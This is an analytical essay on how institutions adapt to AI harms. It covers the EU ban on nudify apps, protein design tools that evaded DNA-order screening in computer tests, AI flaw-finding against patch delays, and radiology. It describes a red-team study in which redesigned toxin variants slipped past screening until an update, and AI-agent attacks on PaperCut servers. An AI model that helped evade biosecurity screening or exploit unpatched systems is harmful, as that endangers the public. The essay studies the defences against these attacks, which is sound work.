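*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy when Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested them on the morning of 2 December 2026. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The remaining site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

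Mantzarlis and Shultz tested the sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture for its content, and eight began to undress it without payment. Mantzarlis reports that six produced a free nude, while the Austrian Greens report five in a press release on the same research (Grüne, 2026). The sites' main safeguard was a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent.

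The test is good evidence that the sites were available, but weak evidence of what each would do with a real victim's photograph, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the test did not exist. A site that relies on a tick box seems very unlikely to distinguish a real woman from an invented one, but a regulator might need to prove that. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or test the sites, with legal protection, using real photographs that people have donated.

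The regulators were not ready either. EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to enforce the AI Act. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none when the ban began, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

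Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they kept nudify apps off their services, The Brussels Times (2026) reported. Such a request can lead to an investigation, but it is not a finding that anyone broke the law, as tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* notes.

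No regulator can finish a case in a day, so the test shows how well companies and governments had prepared rather than whether enforcement will work. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that Shultz told WIRED the ban was still functioning as "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", which was fair on the first day. Repeating the test after six months would show much more, especially if the researchers also measured visits to smaller sites that might have replaced the large ones.

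Shultz and colleagues argue that the GDPR already prohibited sexual deepfakes of identifiable people, but that its enforcement depends largely on victims noticing the images and complaining. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered one tool, Clothoff, to stop processing Italian users' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). Nearly four months after authorities seized one deepfake site in June 2026, Google searches for ten members of the European Parliament still returned results from it.

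### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can enforce a ban on apps while, as The Next Web points out, the underlying models remain available. AI Forensics found that the network of disguised apps at one point registered about 30 new websites a week. At that rate it could replace ten banned sites in less than three days, though attracting as many visitors would take longer.

One reply is that the sites depend on a much smaller number of ordinary companies. According to the Austrian Greens, all ten sites in the December test used the internet company Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through companies such as Visa or PayPal. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require such suppliers to check their customers. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue (2026), expects the ban to make the images harder to create and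 to force large companies to think more about safeguards.

Hacker's claim seems right for casual users. A 14-year-old who would have found an app through an advert may not bother to make the images if the advert, the app and the free trial disappear, although a determined man with a powerful computer can still run a model at home whatever the EU does. A ban could therefore prevent a lot of harm in schools without coming close to eliminating the technology.

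Another objection concerns the burden of proof. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted by Attack of the Fanboy, argues that requiring victims to be identifiable makes protection harder to obtain. The researcher Silvia Semenzin would require whoever makes or shares an image to prove consent. The EU regulation goes some way towards this, since its recitals say that a system intended to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A tick box doesn't do that, because the person ticking it is not the person in the picture. But someone still has to identify the victim, and that will often be the victim herself.

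The objection about lawful speech applies most strongly to the removal rules. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, told CyberScoop that a platform facing a $53,088 penalty will remove almost anything users report. People could exploit this to suppress legal pictures or criticism. Branum also doubts that the FTC has the staff and experience to police content on this scale.

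A ban on tools mostly avoids this problem, because nobody has to judge thousands of individual posts in two days. According to the EU regulation, its restriction on expression is narrow because it applies only to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. The ban could still affect legitimate developers. According to the Netzpolitik article, AlgorithmWatch warns that making the developers of open models liable for every possible misuse would hinder research and favour the largest companies. Under the regulation, developers need only reasonable safeguards, and regulators should consider how a developer released the system. How well this protects developers will depend on the final guidelines.

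### The dates and the tests

| Date | Sexual images made from ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Capability | Late 2017 for face-swapped videos; June 2019 for undressing a person in a single photograph |
| First harm | Late 2017, when users shared the first videos of actresses |
| First rule | July 2019 for publication, in Virginia; 2 December 2026 for the tools, in the EU |
| Effective control | Not shown |

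The first rule came less than two years after the first harm, but by December 2026 the adaptation lag had reached at least nine years and was still growing.

The harm passes the dependence test. People could already fake nudes with photo-editing software, but not on this scale. If each picture took a skilled editor an hour, three million pictures would have taken 1,500 people a year of full-time work. The evidence of dependence is strongest for private individuals and schoolchildren, because celebrities were already worth an editor's time.

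It also passes the **control failure** test, although the safeguard was informal. People relied on nobody being able to show them naked without a real nude picture or a lot of work, and the usual advice to teenagers assumed the same. Making such an image now takes so little effort that effort no longer limits the number of victims. App-store review and advertising rules have stopped some of the tools, but not reliably.

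**Legal fit** depends on the place and date. English law had a clear gap until January 2024 because the 2015 offence excluded altered images. The case for a gap in EU law is weaker. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna", but Italy had already used data protection law against one of the tools.

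The apps do not meet the **speed** test, because governments had years of warning. Grok comes closer, since no public investigation could have finished in 11 days. But X could see the images on its own network and could have switched the feature off at any time.

In England, fake nudes were a new category of risk until January 2024. By December 2026, they were an old form of abuse that software had made easy enough for schoolchildren to commit, and the main failure was in enforcement.

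## Protein design tools and the screening of DNA orders

Nudify apps had been harming people for well over a year before any legislature acted. With protein design software, by contrast, researchers found in 2023 that it could probably defeat a safeguard against biological weapons, and they helped to repair the safeguard before any known attempt to exploit the weakness. Nobody has documented any harm, though the repair reached only part of the industry.

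### Designs, orders and checks

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and they carry out most of the functions in living cells. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. Protein design models learn from known proteins and suggest new sequences for a chosen shape or function. Early uses of protein engineering included stain removers for laundry detergent, and recent ones include antidotes to snake venom, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) reports that some groups have designed proteins that bind to influenza virus or SARS-CoV-2, which might lead to new treatments.

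A protein design is only a computer file. To make the protein, a scientist usually orders DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. The DNA ships within days, and the scientist then puts it into cells. Most laboratories depend on an outside supplier for the DNA, so the order is a convenient point for a check.

The supplier's software compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match does not prove bad intent, since people who develop vaccines and antidotes have good reasons to order such sequences.

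Screening by similarity was a reasonable control because, until recently, almost anyone who wanted a dangerous protein had to copy one from nature, and a copy resembles the original. Similarity is also much easier to compute than function. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, screening and customer checks made it less likely that anyone could get known pathogen sequences from participating companies without scrutiny.

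Suppliers can't flag every sequence that faintly resembles a toxin, because staff would have to investigate too many harmless orders. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of which contain a dangerous sequence. If its software wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders, or 100 for every dangerous one. Flagging weaker resemblances would catch more disguised sequences but also produce more false alarms.

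### What the screening study found

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether freely available design tools could redesign a toxin so that screening software would not recognise it. They generated thousands of variants of one toxin on a computer and tested them with the help of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The variants passed the existing filters, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's Microsoft page about the research, which dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023.

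The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), tested four screening systems on more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. At first, the systems could not reliably detect the variants. After a software update, they detected an average of about 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep working.

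The 97% figure covers only the variants that a computer predicted would work. Catching the others matters less if those predictions are right, but Wittmann and colleagues did not test them. They made none of the variants in a laboratory, so the study did not show that any of them would be toxic.

In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later tested the approach in the laboratory on harmless proteins. Their results suggest that the design tools may not be able to produce proteins that still work but differ enough from the originals to escape the updated software. Testing real toxins would create the danger the study was meant to assess, but harmless proteins are an imperfect guide to how toxins would behave.

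The same team gave the updated software a harder test, using shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four systems detected these pieces well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The team concludes that updated screening works against widely used design tools, but expects it to become less effective as those tools improve.

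The obvious long-term answer is to screen for what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues that this is feasible because physics and chemistry allow only a small share of possible sequences to work as proteins, and proposes starting with toxins, the easiest targets. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no such system was ready for use as of July 2026.

### From a private report to a published repair

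Horvitz and Wittmann delayed publishing their finding because DNA suppliers had no fix ready. They followed a procedure that computer security teams use for newly discovered software flaws, and brought in a small group of experts under confidentiality. They were willing to include people who could already reproduce the experiment within hours, since secrecy would not have kept the knowledge from them.

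The group spent ten months developing and testing an update, which it distributed to synthesis companies around the world. If the ten months began with the October 2023 report, the update was finished by about August 2024. The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, 23 months after the report. The group withheld the sensitive data, and other researchers have to apply for access through IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva.

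Before anyone was hurt, the group completed the whole resilience cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe. This was easier because few organisations were involved. The chief executives of two leading suppliers took part, and a few developers of screening software could protect many suppliers. Horvitz's page calls the four partners DNA synthesis companies, but the contributors included makers of screening software, such as RTX BBN Technologies.

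The companies also wanted screening. A DNA supplier gains very little from selling one dangerous order and could lose its whole business after an attack, whereas the seller of a nudify app earns money from the harmful use. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening.

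Finally, the repair was a software update to a check that suppliers already ran. It required no new factories or laws, and customers could go on ordering DNA as before. The repair would have been much harder if nobody had been screening orders.

The extra time probably came from the difficulty of turning a computer design into a working weapon. Toner's adaptation buffer doesn't explain it, because the design tools were already open to everyone when Horvitz and Wittmann tested them. Most public accounts of the repair come from people who took part in it and have an interest in its success. However, one outside expert told the Science Media Centre that the important thing was that researchers had recognised the problem early.

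### Companies and machines outside the repair

An update protects only the suppliers that install it. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that many responsible suppliers follow a common protocol, but nothing forces the others to. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

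Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it will screen both orders and customers. They work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and Alexanian also worked on the Microsoft study. Determined attackers can look for a company that doesn't screen, so reaching the goal would stop fewer than 80% of them. This is presumably why they also want to keep buyers from finding out which companies might let an order through.

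DNA made on benchtop synthesisers is harder to screen because the machines print it in the buyer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine sends it for checking. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. The price of screening need not be an obstacle, since *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) describes a free, automated system that works with benchtop machines and keeps customers' orders private.

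### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

American screening policy began with an earlier scare in 2002, when researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework released in April 2024 then required anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy from suppliers that screened orders. But in May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

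The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that it will come fully into force in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
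- check its customers' identities;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop machines sold under the policy must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Researchers can lose their funding over a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their whole institution. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers this a real improvement on companies vouching for themselves.

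Privately funded laboratories and individuals are still free to buy from suppliers that do not screen. The policy also leaves out machines already in use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

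The earlier framework shows how a rule can require technology that isn't ready yet. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October 2026 suppliers would have to catch sequences whose function made them dangerous, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. The promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October, and nobody had a function-based screening system ready to use.

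A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, but neither had passed by 12 November 2026.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding screening requirements in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) notes that these efforts, like those in the United States and New Zealand, still focus on comparing orders with lists of known pathogens.

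American rules may also influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to American customers, without waiting for a treaty. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a small company that sells only at home would have little reason to adopt it.

### Is laboratory skill the main barrier?

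Many biologists think people worry too much about designs and underestimate how hard it is to make anything from them. To turn DNA into a weapon, somebody still has to produce the protein or organism, keep it stable and find a way to deliver it. Much of that work depends on practical skills that are difficult to learn from text.

The best evidence for this view is a randomised trial of 153 people, reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, though it brought modest gains at intermediate stages. But in another study, which used eight sets of tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

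A later analysis argues that such trials understate the danger because the skill barrier is lower than people assume, and reports that newer models can give accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure. Accurate guidance is weaker evidence than a novice completing the work, but the trial is also becoming dated. It tested chatbots, so it provides no direct evidence about protein design tools. Trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked, are also a concern.

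Automation might lower the barrier further. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. They note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

Laboratory skill therefore probably remains the main barrier for amateurs. This makes the 3% of variants that the updated software missed less worrying, but screening should continue because it is most useful against the few people who have the skill. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents, which can carry out several research steps on their own, may already have made many screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated further. They accept that screening may one day become too weak to remain a priority. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether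 an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

### The dates and the tests

| Date | Protein design tools and DNA screening |
|---|---|
| Capability | October 2023, for variants that escaped screening in computer tests; nobody has shown that they would be toxic |
| First harm | None documented |
| First rule | April 2024 for the American funding condition, which the government sent back for revision in 2025; November 2026 for its replacement, fully in force from October 2027 |
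| Effective control | Partial: tests published in July 2026 support the updated software against current design tools, but many suppliers and machines remain outside it |

The adaptation lag was less than two years for suppliers that installed the update. For the industry as a whole, it had passed three years by November 2026 and was still growing.

Nobody can apply the **dependence** test properly without a harm to examine. Disguising a protein on this scale seems to require design software, but an attacker might also be able to order an undisguised natural sequence from a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

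The evidence for control failure is fairly strong, although it comes from simulations. The screening software recognised known sequences but missed the redesigned ones, and the researchers could explain why. A software update then restored most of the protection.

On **legal fit**, making a biological weapon was already a crime in the United States, but the law did not require every DNA supplier to check what it was selling. Protein design models made this existing gap more serious. The risk fails the **speed** test because the people responsible for screening had time to update their software before any known harm.

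As of November 2026, protein design tools have therefore not created a new category of risk. They could if they begin to produce working toxins unlike anything in nature before anyone can screen DNA orders for what the encoded proteins do.

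## Finding software flaws faster than they can be repaired

The group that repaired DNA screening borrowed its procedure from computer security, where such work is constant and much larger in scale. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, identified 495 software flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same period, which implies about 35,000 new flaws in six months. AI systems have become good at finding flaws but have so far done much less to get repairs installed faster.

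### From discovery to installation

A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The researcher agrees not to publish the flaw for a time, often 90 days, while the maintainers check the report, write a repair (a "patch") and release it. Users then have to install the patch.

Software can do much of the searching for flaws and can draft a repair, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the report is right and whether the repair will break something else. A hospital that receives the patch has to find every machine that runs the program, check that its other systems will still work, and choose a time to restart the machines. Meanwhile, attackers can learn that the flaw exists by reading the patch notice meant for users.

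Delays in installing patches could be disastrous long before AI could help attackers. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017, and the WannaCry attack exploited it 59 days later. The attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay from a venture capital firm.

### Time to exploitation

Time to exploitation is the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack that uses the flaw it fixes. It is negative if the attack came first. The longest series of measurements comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

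| Period | Average time to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020–21 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The 2020–21 figure is from Ezra and Zhang. The others are from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

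The fall in Mandiant's average does not measure how much faster attackers have become, because the average combines zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, with flaws they first exploit afterwards. If attackers exploit seven flaws ten days before the patch and three flaws 40 days after it, the average is five days. If the split changes to eight and two, the average drops to zero, even though the timing for each group is the same. Of the 138 flaws Mandiant studied for 2023, 97 were zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* notes that better detection might explain some of the increase in zero-days.

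Attackers also sped up. Of the flaws first exploited in 2023 after a patch was released, attackers exploited 29% within a week of the patch and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. Only two took more than six months, whereas in earlier years at least a quarter had.

Other companies publish very different figures. Garrity gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports the security company Rapid7's average of three days. Garrity counted every flaw first known to be exploited in those six months, including old ones, whereas Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws in one quarter. Both measure from when a flaw becomes public, so neither figure can be used to extend Mandiant's series.

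AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall, since the average was already down to five days in 2023. Mandiant says in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that it doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Time to repair

Time to repair here means the time until users have installed the patch. The best data come from Qualys, a security company that supplied more than a billion records to Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The records cover flaws listed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds a flaw only when there is evidence that attackers are using it. Qualys tracked the share of affected installations that remained unpatched each week after the listing. This measure includes unfinished repairs, which an average of completed repair times would wrongly leave out.

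*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the share of installations still unpatched after 28 days fell from about 35% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35% in 2025. Its totals imply a share of about 45% in 2022, so the 2025 rise reversed about half of the previous two years' improvement. Over the same four years, the number of installations needing a patch rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, though some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

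Verizon suggests the data may show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on how fast any process that depends on human approval can go. That conclusion seems premature, because the share left unpatched changed by 18 percentage points in two years. Abbasi proposes automated patching, which Qualys sells.

Published repair times vary widely. CyberScoop reports that Verizon's median rose from 32 days to 43 in a study of more than 13,000 organisations. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws. An American health research official told Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* that health care takes 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors. The studies cover different organisations and probably start counting at different points, but none suggests that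 a typical organisation finishes repairs within a few days. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so the models released in 2026 did not cause the slowdown it found.

### How long the exposure lasts

If both intervals start on the day the patch comes out, then

days of exposure = time to repair − time to exploitation

and a negative result means that the patch was in place before the first attack. Suppose an organisation always takes 43 days to install a patch.

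| Time to exploitation | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 63 days | None, with 20 days to spare |
| 32 days | 11 days |
| 5 days | 38 days |
| −7 days | 50 days |

The organisation is no slower than before, but it has gone from safe to exposed for seven weeks. If it halved its time to repair, the exposure in the last row would fall to about 28 days. Even if it installed every patch on the day of release, it would be exposed for the seven days before the patch existed. During those days it has to rely on other defences, such as keeping the vulnerable machine off the public internet. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec similarly argues that organisations should assume attackers will exploit their systems (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*).

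The calculation applies only to flaws that attackers use, and they never use most published flaws. An organisation that correctly guesses which ones matter can therefore do much better than the average. Abbasi reports that organisations patched 63.7 million installations in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. But the workload grew faster, and the share they patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

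### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest for systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and also found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database (DARPA, 2024).

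The seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 at the final in August 2025, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA gives success rates of 86% for finding flaws, up from 37% at the semifinal, and 68% for patching them, up from 25%. It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80%. Both rates for the final match a total of 63, the number of challenges. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted flaws, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%.

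The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be proving that a flaw exists, patching it, assessing someone else's report, or some combination of these, so $152 is not the price of a repaired flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single buyer would probably pay less per flaw, because the teams duplicated each other's work. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems.

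The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found another 83 flaws in important open-source software by March 2026, when a follow-up prize scheme ended.

Google built a similar tool, Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite in 2024. In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had reported its first 20 flaws, mostly in open-source software.

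### General-purpose models in 2026

The contest's systems were built for one task, but they relied heavily on general language models. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes them as using these models to find and patch flaws, and DARPA's slides record 1.9 million queries to language models during the final. As the models improved, the specialised software around them became less important.

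*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this capability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of security task it completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which the institute records or estimates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Two general-purpose models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

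The size of the jump is uncertain. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test was too easy to measure its full ability. AISI also limited how much text the models could process, so the results understate what they can do. In separate tests, Mythos Preview completed two simulated attacks on company networks that had no active defences, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three.

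AISI didn't test the models against the contest's systems, so there is no direct evidence that the models are better at finding flaws in source code. The number of findings gives a rougher comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to its latest model before a wider release and let open-source projects seek access through the Linux Foundation. In May Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings, compared with about a hundred real flaws found by all the contest's finalists together.

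Garrity points out that little of this has reached the public record. Anthropic's disclosure ledger contained 1,611 entries and had not grown since its launch, and only 126 findings had become published flaws. More than 150 had passed Anthropic's own deadline for disclosure. Many of the remaining findings may be wrong or trivial, or maintainers may not have dealt with them yet. The public figures don't show which explanation is correct, but in either case the number of findings would be a poor measure of how much safer software has become.

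### The load on maintainers

Maintainers had trouble with AI-written reports well before Glasswing. The open-source project curl, which makes a tool for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026 because of a flood of worthless ones. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg* that the worthless reports took "a serious mental toll to manage" and sometimes a long time to disprove.

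Curl had tried milder measures. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped disclosing it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, LWN reports, but not enough. From February 2026 people could still report flaws through GitHub but no longer received a reward, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

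*curl Removes Bug Bounties* says that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But better reports can increase the workload. Suppose a project's volunteers have 20 hours a week, and it takes them one hour to check a report and eight more to repair a real flaw. Four reports a week, two of them real, take all 20 hours. Twelve reports take 28 hours if two are real, and 92 if ten are. All ten repairs would improve the software, but the volunteers don't have time to make them all.

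Large companies can hire more people to repair flaws, but their customers still have to install the updates. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 the next month.

### Who gains from faster discovery?

Optimists expect defenders to gain in the end. A maintainer who finds a flaw can fix it for everyone and search new code before releasing it, so the supply of easy flaws should shrink. Garrity thinks that giving defenders access to better models is more likely to help defenders than attackers.

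His data partly support this view. Of 1,061 published flaws that people had found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Published flaws rose by 45% in half a year, but newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 involved AI in an operational role. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, within the usual range of 60 to 100.

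But exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so the 1.3% will probably rise. Although some counts are flat, Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that were exploited roughly doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

The pessimistic view is that attackers can use a better model immediately, while defenders have to wait for people to install patches. The best evidence is a campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program. On 31 August 2026, four days after the company published a security notice, an attacker using AI agents began work and broke into the first victim in under four hours. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* reports that the security company GreyNoise identified 395 victims in 48 countries. About half were schools, and the model was cheap and had openly available weights, according to Ezra and Zhang,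 so restricting access to the leading developers' models would not have stopped the campaign.

The campaign did less damage than one might expect from the number of victims. The attacker gained full administrative control at only 12 identified organisations, and an ordinary web firewall blocked at least one attempt.

Both views could be right about different software. A browser that updates itself should become safer as its developers find more flaws. The optimistic argument doesn't work for equipment that no longer receives updates, such as the refrigeration controllers that attackers reached at about 700 French supermarkets in 2026. Small organisations are also worse off if they used to be safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. For the next few years, how quickly fixes are installed probably matters more than how many flaws anyone finds.

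### The dates and the tests

| Date | AI systems that find software flaws |
|---|---|
| Capability | August 2024 at the latest for finding a real flaw; August 2025 for finding and patching most planted ones |
| First harm | 2025, by Anthropic's account of a largely AI-run espionage campaign; 31 August 2026 for the PaperCut campaign |
| First rule | 2026, a CISA directive to American federal agencies that calls for patching within three days in the most urgent cases |
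| Effective control | Not shown |

The directive is about slow patching, not AI. The adaptation lag, measured from August 2024, had passed two years by November 2026 and was still growing.

The evidence that this harm depends on AI is weak. By 2024, attackers were already exploiting flaws before patches came out, and WannaCry caused enormous damage without AI. The PaperCut campaign might have needed a team of skilled people in earlier years, but one campaign isn't enough to establish that total harm has risen.

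The risk partly passes the **control failure** test. Organisations that patch once a month rely on attackers taking longer than that to exploit a flaw, but most of this safety margin had gone by 2023. Curl's bug bounty is a clearer example, because it had worked for years and AI-written reports were the main reason it ended, though people can still report flaws to curl.

**Legal fit** is not a problem, since breaking into computers was already a crime. On **speed**, nobody could have organised a response in the four hours between when the PaperCut attacker started work and the first break-in. But the company had published its notice four days earlier, and an organisation that met CISA's three-day deadline would have been protected.

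As of November 2026, these systems have made an old problem worse but have not created a new kind of risk. That could change if the number of exploited flaws starts to rise as fast as the number of published ones.

The contest's systems and any product sold to scan code still count as task-specific, because the label depends on how a system is used. But the ability to find flaws now comes from general-purpose models. A government that licensed every flaw-finding product would not have restricted the PaperCut attacker, who used a general-purpose model.

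## Radiologists and translators: two professions with different outcomes

The maintainers of curl got more work once AI systems could find software flaws, because somebody still had to check the reports. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, have also stayed busy. Demand for them was at a record in 2025, although software had matched them on some kinds of scan by 2017. Translators have had to compete with much better translation software since about 2017, and their numbers and relative pay have fallen.

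### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. He expected computers to replace them within five years, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology—Without Replacing Radiologists*.

The technical part of the forecast soon looked right. CheXNet, a free program released in 2017, was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the program detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists.

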